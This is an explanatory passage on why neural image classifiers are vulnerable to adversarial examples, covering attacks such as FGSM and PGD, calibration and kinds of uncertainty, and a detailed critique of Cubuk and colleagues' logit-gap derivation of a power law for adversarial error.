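# Why neural classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples: output uncertainty, architecture, data and calibration

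## What is adversarial vulnerability, and what would count as its cause?

Adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of a machine-learning classifier to give a wrong answer after a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that it had classified correctly. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In image recognition, the focus of much of the research, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made GoogLeNet, then a leading image classifier, mislabel a photograph by shifting each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Random noise of the same size usually has little effect, because the effects of the individual pixel changes on the output tend to cancel out.

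Classifiers with different architectures, trained on different parts of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example. Researchers have proposed many theories of why classifiers are vulnerable, but according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), the field has still not reached a consensus. Comparing the theories requires some vocabulary and one short derivation.

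### From scores to boundaries

A neural classifier turns an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values) into one score per class. These scores are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function then converts the logits z₁, …, zₖ into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

Softmax converts logits of 4 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "truck" into probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The largest probability is the network's confidence. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits. The difference between the highest and second-highest logits is the logit gap, written Δ₁₂, which is 1 in this example.

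The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two logits tie. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, define an input's distance to the boundary between two classes as the size of the smallest displacement that produces a tie. They stress that this distance is very different from a margin between outputs, such as the gap between the top two logits. The logit gap can be read directly from the network's outputs, but computing the exact distance is intractable for a deep network. Much of the dispute about the causes of adversarial vulnerability concerns how far the gap can serve as a proxy for the distance.

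### Budgets, attacks and defences

Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on how its size is measured. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum allowed value of the chosen norm. Pixel values range from 0 to 255 in some papers and from 0 to 1 in others, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the first scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the second. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing every one of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74.

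A value of ε therefore means little on its own. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8 on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On the same scale, the MNIST budget is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow and colleagues. It uses the loss L, the penalty that training tries to reduce, which rises as the probability of the correct class falls. The gradient of L with respect to the input shows, pixel by pixel, which direction raises the loss. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

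adversarial input = x + ε · sign(∇L)

On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the result back inside the budget if it falls outside. It usually starts from a random point near the original image. Mądry and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 87.3% that scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The same network's adversarial error, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, was therefore 31.2 percentage points under FGSM and 41.5 under twenty-step PGD. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs classified correctly under every change within the budget, so accuracy under any one attack is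 only an upper bound on it.

That network was a product of adversarial training. At each step of such training an attack looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and the weights then move so as to lower the loss at that worst point:

minimise over weights: average over the data of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(x + δ) ]

The protection had a price: ordinary training of the same kind of network reached 95.2% on clean images.

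Many other defences scored well because of gradient masking, where gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. They also list warning signs of gradient masking, such as one-step attacks beating iterated ones, or random search finding adversarial examples where gradient search finds none.

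High confidence alone can mask gradients. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that the gradient of the usual loss shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class nears one, until the computer rounds it to exactly zero. They took a CIFAR-10 defence with this problem and divided its logits by constants of up to 1,000. This didn't change the predictions, but it made the PGD attack, which had been nearly useless, much more effective.

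Their remedy is AutoAttack, which combines two self-tuning versions of PGD, another gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which queries the network without using gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published models. For all but two, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10%. A claim that a change made a network more robust deserves little trust until the network has been tested against an attack this strong.

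### Gap divided by sensitivity

A first-order approximation connects the logit gap to the distance. Write g(x) for the winning logit minus the logit of one rival class. For a small change δ,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x) · δ

The prediction is on the point of changing when the right-hand side reaches zero, so the attacker needs ∇g(x) · δ = −g(x). By Hölder's inequality, the product ∇g(x) · δ can be no larger than the size of δ times the size of the gradient, and a well-aimed δ attains that limit. It follows that

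distance to the boundary ≈ g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖

The numerator is the gap, and the denominator is the sensitivity, which is how fast the gap changes as the input moves. Elsayed and colleagues explain that the budget determines which norm to use for the gradient: ℓ2 for an ℓ2 budget, and ℓ1 (the sum of absolute values) for an ℓ∞ budget.

Suppose a toy image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.35, and a linear classifier has logits 3x₁ + x₂ for class A and 5x₂ for class B. The logits are 2.75 and 1.75, so the classifier predicts class A with a gap of 1 and a confidence of 73%. The gap is 3x₁ − 4x₂, so its gradient with respect to the image is (3, −4), which has an ℓ2 norm of 5 and an ℓ1 norm of 7.

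- Under an ℓ2 budget the distance is 1/5 = 0.2. The nearest tie lies at (0.68, 0.51), where both logits equal 2.55.
- Under an ℓ∞ budget the distance is 1/7, or about 0.143. The attacker lowers the first pixel and raises the second by that amount.

For a linear classifier, the smallest ℓ2 change needed to alter the predicted class moves the input in a straight line to the nearest class boundary. *DeepFool* (2015) gives an exact formula for this change for any number of classes.

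Multiplying every weight by ten raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%, but it also makes the gradient ten times larger, so both distances stay the same. A wider gap increases robustness only if the gradient does not grow in proportion.

The number of pixels affects the denominator because the ℓ1 size of the gradient is a sum over all pixel values. Suppose an image has 3,072 values and the gap changes at a rate of 0.1 with each. The ℓ1 size of the gradient is then about 307, and an ℓ∞ change of 0.0033, less than one step on the 0–255 scale, closes a gap of 1.

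In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, so the rule can overestimate or underestimate the distance. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) turns the rule into a guarantee by replacing the gradient at x with the largest gradient in a ball around x. No change smaller than the resulting figure, capped at the ball's radius, can alter the prediction. The proof in *Neural Expansion* (2026) instead keeps the error term that the linear approximation drops and subtracts it from the gap. Once that error is as large as the gap, the bound guarantees nothing. With more than two classes, the class with the second-highest score may not be the nearest, because the gap to a lower-scoring class may close faster as the input changes. The true distance is therefore the smallest over all the other classes.

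### Three kinds of uncertainty

A small logit gap invites the description "uncertain", but the word has several meanings in this literature.

Output uncertainty means that the network's top scores are close, whatever the reason. It can occur even for a sharp photograph of a cat that every person labels "cat", if the network computes 5.1 for "cat" and 5.0 for "dog".

Label uncertainty is real ambiguity about the class. For example, half of a group of people might call a blurred thumbnail a cat and the other half a dog. More images of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity.

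Model uncertainty comes from having too little data to determine which function is right. If the training set has no pictures of hairless cats, several networks can fit it equally well and still disagree about a photograph of one. Adding labelled pictures of hairless cats would remove the disagreement.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the contrast between the last two with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as about how the coin will land, but only the uncertainty about the word can be removed by looking it up. They call the irreducible kind aleatoric and the reducible kind epistemic. They reserve "model uncertainty" for doubt about the right family of functions, which is one part of epistemic uncertainty. The line between the two kinds depends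 on what one holds fixed. Classes that overlap when described by one feature may separate once a second is added, just as a sharper copy of the thumbnail might show that the animal is a cat.

The scores don't necessarily reflect either kind of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of confident failure, in which the image classifier EfficientNet labels a test image "stone wall" with 87.63% certainty. So anyone who attributes adversarial vulnerability to "uncertainty" has to specify which kind they mean, and evidence for one kind does not support a claim about another.

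### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions.

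Suppose a classifier labels 100 images:

| Bin | Images | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 40 | 0.70 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Upper | 60 | 0.95 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.08.

Binning can hide calibration errors. Suppose the lower bin contains 20 images at confidence 0.65, of which 17 are right, and 20 at 0.75, of which 13 are right. The network is underconfident by 0.20 on the first group and overconfident by 0.10 on the second, and the two errors largely cancel when the groups share a bin. Splitting the bin raises the ECE to 0.12. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that binning can hide errors in this way. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, for a squared-error version of the measure, the binned quantity is a weaker standard than the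 unbinned one and finite-sample estimates of it are biased.

The formula does not include the gradient or distances between inputs. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, where robustness concerns the input space and calibration concerns the output space. In the two-pixel example, multiplying the weights by ten raised the confidence from 73% to 99.995% but did not move the boundary. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one positive number to adjust confidence, does not move it either.

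### What an explanation has to do

Any classifier that uses more than one class has a boundary, and some inputs may lie close to it, so a theory that shows only that adversarial examples exist explains very little. It also has to explain how many ordinary inputs lie within a tiny perturbation budget of the boundary. Mądry and colleagues trained a small MNIST network in the ordinary way to 99.2% accuracy, and FGSM at a budget of 0.3 cut that to 6.4%. After adversarial training, the same architecture was 95.6% accurate under FGSM and 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack in their tests. Both networks have boundaries, so a proposed cause of adversarial vulnerability has to explain why their accuracy under attack differs so much.

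An explanation also has to predict what happens when someone changes the supposed cause and holds everything else fixed. This is hard to test, because widening the logit gaps may also raise sensitivity, as in the toy example, or may only mask the gradients. Even a clean result can have several explanations. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) varies image resolution and finds that smaller perturbations are enough to fool the networks as resolution rises, but its conclusion leaves undecided whether the source is high-dimensional geometry itself, the structure of real data, or some property of the networks.

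The claim that no robust classifier exists is different from the claim that training does not find one. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can represent any function to arbitrary accuracy, including functions that resist small perturbations, but that training is not guaranteed to find such a function. Shallow linear models lack the capacity to represent one. A failed training run is therefore hard to interpret. Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD and found that the networks collapsed to predicting a single class for every input, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate. They attribute the collapse to lack of capacity, but it does not rule out a robust solution that the training missed.

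The main candidates are these:

- Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, trace vulnerability to output uncertainty, because many inputs have small logit gaps in every architecture and dataset they studied.
- Goodfellow and colleagues blame linearity, which lets many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the output.
- *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) locates the weakness in the architecture.
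- Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point to superposition, the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions, so that features interfere.
- *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* puts the cause in the excessive dimension of the sets of inputs that a network treats as one concept.
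- On the data explanation, networks learn non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.
- A related view is that networks become brittle just outside the thin region of input space that the training data occupy.
- The training explanation holds that robust solutions exist and that standard training settles on fragile ones.
- The most pessimistic view is that the task itself, through ambiguous labels or high dimension, leaves no classifier both accurate and robust.

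Some of these can be true together. Stevinson and colleagues, for example, present superposition as a complement to explanations from data and architecture.

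## How is adversarial error derived from gaps between a network's outputs?

The output-uncertainty explanation began when Cubuk and colleagues attacked a wide range of image classifiers with very small perturbation budgets and found that adversarial error grew with the budget ε in nearly the same way in all of them. They derived this pattern from the logit gap using a version of the gap-over-sensitivity rule. The derivation assumes that the network responds linearly to the perturbation, that its clean accuracy is perfect, that every input has the same sensitivity, that the runner-up class replaces the original prediction, and that the logits are independent.

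### A shared error curve

At small budgets the adversarial error followed a power law:

adversarial error ≈ A · ε^B

The constant A sets how large the errors are, and the exponent B sets how fast they grow as the budget increases. Doubling the budget doubles the error if B is 1 and quadruples it if B is 2.

The largest networks in the study classified ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They included several versions of Inception and ResNet, and NASNet-A, an architecture found by automated search. Under FGSM, all of them had exponents between 0.9 and 1.1 at budgets below 0.2 on the 0–255 scale. At 0.2 they had already lost 10 to 25 percentage points of accuracy. A change of 0.2 is a fifth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so rounding the attacked image to whole pixel values would erase it.

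For MNIST, Cubuk and colleagues sampled thousands of networks at random. Some were fully connected, with one to four hidden layers of 30 to 2,000 units, and others were simple convolutional networks. They also tested a linear model, which has no hidden layers. For CIFAR-10, they used a 32-layer ResNet with a clean accuracy of 92.6%.

They varied the attack too. The one-step least-likely-class attack comes from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. It moves every pixel by ε, like FGSM, but in the direction that raises the probability of the class the network ranked last:

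adversarial input = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, least likely class))

This attack was the only one with a clearly different exponent:

| Networks | Attack | Exponent B | Growth in error when ε doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet models, ε below 0.2 | FGSM | 0.9–1.1 | 1.9–2.1 times |
| Sampled MNIST networks | FGSM | 0.9–1.2 | 1.9–2.3 times |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, ε up to 1 | FGSM | 0.99 | 2.0 times |
| Fully connected MNIST network, shuffled labels | FGSM | 1.2 | 2.3 times |
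| Fully connected MNIST network | ℓ2 version of FGSM | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| Fully connected MNIST network | FGSM | 1.2 | 2.3 times |
| Fully connected MNIST network | 20-step PGD | 1.3 | 2.5 times |
| ImageNet models | Least likely class | 1.8–2.2 | 3.5–4.6 times |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 models | Least likely class | 1.8–2.5 | 3.5–5.7 times |

Cubuk and colleagues also trained a fully connected network on MNIST images with randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised every label. Because these labels had no connection with the digits, the network had nothing to generalise, so they measured its adversarial error on the training images. The exponent was 1.2, the same as for the fully connected network trained on the true labels.

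Adversarially trained ImageNet networks also followed the curve. Kurakin and colleagues had trained an Inception v3 network on batches in which half the images were altered with the one-step least-likely-class attack. The network was 77.6% accurate on clean images and between 73.5% and 74.5% accurate under the same attack at budgets from 2 to 16. The protection did not extend to an iterated version of the attack, which cut accuracy to 29.1% at a budget of 2 and to 1.5% at 16.

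At budgets below 0.2, adversarially trained networks largely lost even their protection against single-step attacks. Cubuk and colleagues found that FGSM reduced their accuracy by up to 20 points in this range. At 0.2, the ordinary NASNet-A had a lower adversarial error than the adversarially trained Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet v2. This may be partly because the training rarely used such small budgets. Kurakin and colleagues observed that a network trained at one fixed budget becomes robust only to that budget, so they drew budgets at random from a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 16. Only about 2% of those draws fall below 0.2.

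The power law must break down as ε grows, because a network's accuracy cannot fall below zero. Kurakin and colleagues tested an ordinary Inception v3 with the one-step least-likely-class attack. Its accuracy fell from 78.4% to 30.8% at a budget of 2, then changed little, to 27.2% at 4 and 8 and 29.5% at 16. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that different mechanisms may produce the errors at small and large budgets, and their derivation covers only small budgets.

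### From the logits to a threshold

The derivation uses the ℓ2 version of FGSM, which moves the image a Euclidean distance ε along the gradient of the loss:

adversarial input = x + ε · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂

Let J be the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each logit changes with each pixel value, and let e be the list of rates at which the loss changes with each logit. By the chain rule, ∇L = Je. To first order, the attack then changes the logits z as follows:

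z(adversarial input) ≈ z(x) + ε · Γ(x), where Γ(x) = JᵀJe / ‖Je‖₂

Each entry Γᵢ is the rate at which the attack changes logit i. This step assumes a linear response, because it drops terms of order ε² and higher.

Now rank the logits so that z₁ is the highest, and write Δ₁ⱼ for the gap between the highest and the j-th highest. The attack changes this gap to Δ₁ⱼ − ε(Γⱼ − Γ₁). The j-th class draws level with the first when the gap reaches zero, which happens at

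ε̂ⱼ = Δ₁ⱼ / (Γⱼ − Γ₁)

The network's prediction changes at the smallest positive threshold over all the rival classes. If the runner-up is the first to draw level, the threshold is

ε̂ = Δ₁₂ / (Γ₂ − Γ₁)

This is the rule from the previous section, with the size of the gap's gradient replaced by the speed at which this attack closes the gap. In the two-pixel example, with logits of 3x₁ + x₂ for class A and 5x₂ for class B, the attack moves the pixels in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). Per unit of distance, class A's logit falls by 1 and class B's rises by 4, so Γ₁ = −1, Γ₂ = 4 and the gap of 1 closes at ε̂ = 1/5, which equals the true ℓ2 distance. With more than two classes, the gradient of the loss also depends on the other logits, so the attack may not move straight toward the nearest tie, and ε̂ can be larger than the distance.

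Cubuk and colleagues compared the linear thresholds with the real ones for every image in the MNIST test set. The two agreed closely when a small perturbation was enough to fool the network, and less closely otherwise.

On ImageNet, the linear range is very short. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an image can move before a network's response differs from the linear prediction by more than 10%. It tested seven trained image encoders, the parts of a network that turn an image into the features from which a classifier computes its logits. Along random directions, the median distance was an average pixel change (root mean square) of between 0.05 and 0.31 on the 0–255 scale. Along the direction to which each encoder was most sensitive, at least 90% of images passed the 10% threshold before 0.1. The ImageNet power law extends to 0.2, so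 much of it probably lies outside the range in which the linear formula is accurate.

Szymkowiak and colleagues' test of DeepFool shows roughly how large the error is. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear, steps just past the nearest boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the label changes. If the response were linear, one step would always be enough. On four ImageNet classifiers, the first step changed the label in just 8.5% to 39.4% of images. The median first step was only 0.06 to 0.13 on the 0–255 scale, and the median change in the score difference was 66% to 94% of the linear prediction.

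For these networks, the linear threshold is usually too low, though often not by much. If the real change were the same fraction of the predicted change at every small budget, A would be smaller and B would still be 1. But the fraction seems to fall as the step grows. The same team tested ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar images that, much like FGSM, moves every pixel by a fixed amount along the sign of a gradient. At ODIN's step of 0.357, the median change in its score was 31% to 64% of the linear prediction. A fraction that shrinks as ε grows flattens the error curve, so the fitted B should be somewhat below 1.

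If the network classifies every clean image correctly, its adversarial error at a budget ε is the share of images whose threshold ε̂ is at most ε. Real networks misclassify some clean images, but Cubuk and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that the form of the error curve hardly depended on clean accuracy in their experiments.

### One sensitivity for every input

The speeds Γᵢ(x) differ from image to image and depend on the whole Jacobian, which makes the distribution of thresholds hard to calculate. Cubuk and colleagues therefore replace each speed with its average over the dataset, written ⟨Γᵢ⟩. Physicists call this kind of substitution a mean-field approximation. The threshold becomes

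ε̂ ≈ Δ₁₂ / (⟨Γ₂⟩ − ⟨Γ₁⟩)

The denominator is now a single number for the whole network, so the logit gap alone determines which images are easy to fool. The adversarial error at budget ε is the share of images whose logit gap is smaller than ε(⟨Γ₂⟩ − ⟨Γ₁⟩).

On MNIST, the thresholds from this cruder formula still correlated strongly with the real ones. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) later ran a larger check in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, using 32 adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. They used the FAB attack to estimate the ℓ∞ distance from each test image to the boundary. The Kendall rank correlation between this distance and the logit gap was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the 32 networks. A value of 0.75 means that, in seven out of eight pairs of images, the image with the larger gap was also farther from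 the boundary.

The other two networks, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.43, were trained with methods designed to directly push the boundary away from the training images. The network with 0.28 ranked only 64% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance, so the gap can be a poor proxy for distance even in a fairly robust network. Ngnawé and colleagues also found that the correlation didn't depend on robust accuracy. They did not run the comparison on ordinary networks, where nearly every image lies close to the boundary and the distances may be uninformative.

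There is also a theoretical reason to suspect that speed and gap are related. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) presents a solvable model of networks that minimise the usual training loss. In that model, an attack disturbs logits with large gaps more than logits with small ones. Replacing the speeds with one average would then make images with large gaps look safer than they are.

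The formula also assumes that a successful attack changes the prediction to the runner-up class. Cubuk and colleagues report that this happened in more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks at budgets below 50 on the 0–255 scale. Seguin and colleagues saw a similar tendency in ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, where ordinarily trained networks often mistook an image for the class that came second, on average, for images of its true class. Adversarially trained networks spread their mistakes over slightly more classes.

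The assumption fails more often when the attacker works through a different network. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) studied 289,244 adversarial examples that were built against one network and also fooled another. Each attack aimed at a chosen class on the first network, and many used a perturbation budget of 38 on the 0–255 scale. The fooled network chose a class it had ranked second or third for the original image in 59.6% of cases, and one it had ranked second to fifth in 71.1%. More than a quarter of the examples therefore landed outside the original top five, and a theory based on Δ₁₂ alone explains little about them.

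### How often do the top two logits nearly tie?

The remaining step is to derive the distribution of the gap. Cubuk and colleagues assume that the N logits are independent draws from a single distribution, whose shape they leave unspecified. Let P be the density of this distribution and F(r) the probability that a draw falls below r.

For the gap between the highest and the j-th highest logit to equal Δ, one logit must lie at some value r and another at r + Δ. A further j − 2 logits must fall between them, and the remaining N − j must lie below r. Multiplying the probabilities of these events, counting the ways to assign the logits to the positions, and adding up over all values of r gives

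density of Δ₁ⱼ at Δ = N(N−1) · (N−2 choose j−2) · ∫ F(r)^(N−j) · [F(r+Δ) − F(r)]^(j−2) · P(r) · P(r+Δ) dr

When Δ is small, the chance that a given logit falls between r and r + Δ is about Δ · P(r). Each of the j − 2 logits in between therefore contributes one factor of Δ, and

density of Δ₁ⱼ at Δ ≈ C · Δ^(j−2), where C = N(N−1) · (N−2 choose j−2) · ∫ F(r)^(N−j) · P(r)^j dr

For the runner-up, j is 2 and the power of Δ drops out, so the density of Δ₁₂ tends to a positive constant as the gap shrinks to zero. For the third-ranked class, the density shrinks to zero in proportion to the gap, because two logits must both be close to the highest one.

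Ten logits drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 make a simple case. F(r) is r and P(r) is 1, so for the runner-up C = 90 · ∫ r⁸ dr = 90/9 = 10. For the third-placed class C = 90 · 8 · ∫ r⁷ dr = 720/8 = 90, so the density near zero is 90 · Δ₁₃. The exact probabilities are:

| Size of gap | Share with a smaller Δ₁₂ | Share with a smaller Δ₁₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 4.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 0.43% |
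| 0.02 | 18.3% | 1.62% |

Each time the gap doubles, the share in the middle column nearly doubles and the share in the right-hand column nearly quadruples.

To turn the table into adversarial error, suppose that an attack closes the gap between the top two logits at a rate of 0.05 per unit of ε. A budget of 0.1 then closes every gap below 0.005 and fools 4.9% of inputs. A budget of 0.2 fools 9.6%, and a budget of 0.4 fools 18.3%. In general,

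adversarial error ≈ C · (⟨Γ₂⟩ − ⟨Γ₁⟩) · ε

The error is proportional to the budget, so the exponent B is 1. The number of classes, the shape of the logit distribution and the network's sensitivity affect the constant A but not B.

This result holds under a weaker assumption than the mean-field one. If the speed varies between inputs, the share of inputs with thresholds below a small ε is still proportional to ε, provided that near-ties occur at a steady rate whatever the speed. The relevant average is then over inputs whose top two logits are nearly tied, and it may differ from the average over the whole dataset. So the objection from the model of Seguin and colleagues affects the predicted size of the error and the ranking of images more than it affects the exponent.

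Measured exponents should also differ slightly from 1, because the formula is exact only in the limit of small budgets and real measurements cover a range of them. With ten uniform logits, gaps become steadily rarer as they get larger, so the error grows a little more slowly than the budget. A fit to the three budgets above would give an exponent of about 0.95. Where near-ties are rarer than moderate gaps, the error at first grows faster than the budget, and the fitted exponent is above 1. This could explain the exponents of 1.2 on MNIST, which networks classify easily and with wide gaps.

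This derivation fits the least-likely-class attack less well. The rate at which the j-th ranked class catches up with the top class grows as ε^(j−1). If the attack worked only by raising the last-ranked class to the top, the exponent would be 9 with ten classes and 999 on ImageNet, but the measured values are between 1.8 and 2.5. Cubuk and colleagues restrict their formula to attacks that in effect target the second-ranked class, such as FGSM and PGD, and do not derive an exponent for the least-likely-class attack.

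The attack's gradient may explain why the exponent is above 1. To make the least likely class more probable, the attack pushes the other logits down in proportion to their probabilities. When the top two classes are almost tied, it pushes both logits down about equally, which does little to close the gap between them. This attack therefore benefits less from the near-ties that make FGSM effective at tiny budgets.

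### The measured gaps

Logits in a real network are not independent. A photograph that raises the score for one breed of dog will probably raise the scores for other breeds too. So Cubuk and colleagues measured the gaps directly, comparing NASNet-A on ImageNet with five million sets of ten independent uniform logits. They also examined other networks and datasets, including random data.

The density of Δ₁₂ levelled off as the gap approached zero in every case, as the formula predicts, and for NASNet-A it looked essentially the same as for the random logits. For lower-ranked classes, the density fell towards zero as a power of the gap, and the power rose with j, also as predicted. But for large j the powers were typically not the whole numbers the formula gives. Cubuk and colleagues think correlations between the logits are the likely reason. The independence assumption thus works best for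 the runner-up, the only class the error formula uses.

They conclude that training raises the top logit enough for high clean accuracy but does not create correlations strong enough to prevent near-ties. They also state that the statistics of the gaps do not change significantly during training. This can be true only of the distribution's shape near zero, because the distribution as a whole changes. Seguin and colleagues tracked ResNet-18 networks during training on CIFAR-10 and found that ordinary training quickly produced large gaps, spread almost symmetrically around a high average. Under adversarial training, most gaps stayed small for much longer.

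On test images, the adversarially trained networks unexpectedly had much smaller gaps than the ordinary networks. Their gaps were most often close to zero and seldom larger than five. Yet the adversarially trained networks kept 41.5% accuracy under strong attacks, while the ordinary ones kept none. Within a single adversarially trained network, however, images with large gaps survived attack far more often than images with small ones, as expected.

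Both findings can be consistent with the error formula, because A is the product of the density of near-ties and the speed at which an attack closes them. An adversarially trained network can have more near-ties and still make fewer errors if its logits change much more slowly under attack. Measurements by Szymkowiak and colleagues suggest that this happens. Across ResNet-50 encoders trained against increasingly large ℓ2 budgets, the mean squared response to a small random perturbation fell by a factor of about 1,700, so the size of the response fell by a factor of about 41. The range over which the response was linear hardly changed.

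### What Cubuk and colleagues concluded

Cubuk and colleagues attribute adversarial examples primarily to "an inherent uncertainty that neural networks have about their predictions". They mean that the density of Δ₁₂, the gap between the top two logits, does not vanish at zero, so some inputs will always have an arbitrarily small gap. This is output uncertainty, and the derivation contains no term for label or model uncertainty.

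They conclude that the prevalence of adversarial examples is not due to the depth of the model, citing the linear MNIST classifier, whose error followed the same power law. That is good evidence that the pattern doesn't require depth, but it doesn't show whether depth makes a network more or less sensitive, which would change A.

They also say that adversarial error is caused by the large number of images with small gaps, not by the high dimension of the data. As evidence, the exponent barely changed between MNIST images, which have 784 pixel values, and ImageNet images, which have about 150,000 at a common resolution. However, none of their image datasets was low-dimensional, and under an ℓ∞ budget the number of pixels can affect how fast an attack closes the gap. A shared exponent cannot rule out that effect.

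Their position on overfitting is narrower than the abstract may suggest. It lists overfitting, along with high dimension and excessive linearity, among the explanations that earlier studies had focused on, and offers inherent uncertainty instead. From an experiment with shuffled labels, they conclude that the shared curve does not result from the specific content of the datasets or from a model's ability to generalise. A network that had memorised random labels had the same exponent as one that had learned to recognise digits. This rules out overfitting as the source of the exponent, but overfitting could still affect the size of the error.

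They also treat the size of the error as something that can be improved. In their experiments, a training penalty on uncertain outputs and a search for better architectures both reduced it. They call only the form of the curve universal.

Cubuk and colleagues weakened their causal claim in a later version. In the abstract for a 2018 workshop, they wrote that the distributions of logit differences "have a universal functional form", and that this form leads to the power law. They no longer described uncertainty as the origin of adversarial examples.

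## Does the shared error curve show that output uncertainty is the cause?

The 2018 abstract from Cubuk and colleagues gives no reason for dropping the claim about the origin of adversarial examples, and Google's own page for Cubuk and colleagues' paper still carries the original wording. Both abstracts list the same datasets, models and attacks, so what changed was the inference. In its original form it has three steps:

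1. In every network they studied, adversarial error at small budgets grows roughly in proportion to the budget.
2. The logit gap accounts for this, because near-ties between the top two logits occur at a steady rate.
3. Output uncertainty is therefore the main cause of adversarial examples.

Step 1 has broad experimental support, and step 2 follows from the derivation if we accept its assumptions, but step 3 is much harder to defend.

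### Many causes give the same exponent

Adversarial error at a budget ε is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and that lie within ε of the boundary. Let p be the density of these distances at zero. If p is finite and positive, then for small ε

adversarial error ≈ p · ε

This is the power law with B = 1 and A = p, and it holds for any classifier, with or without logits.

Suppose a rule labels temperatures above 20 °C "warm" and all others "cold", the readings are spread evenly from 0 to 40 °C, and an attacker can shift each one by up to ε degrees. The attacker can change the label of any reading within ε of 20, so the error is 2ε/40, which is 2.5% at half a degree, 5% at one degree and 10% at two. The error is proportional to ε, so the exponent is exactly 1. Yet none of the three kinds of uncertainty is present, because the rule computes no scores, the labels are unambiguous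 and more data would change nothing.

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, prove an exact version of this for every classifier with two classes, whatever the measure of distance:

error rate under attack = clean error rate + ε · perimeter

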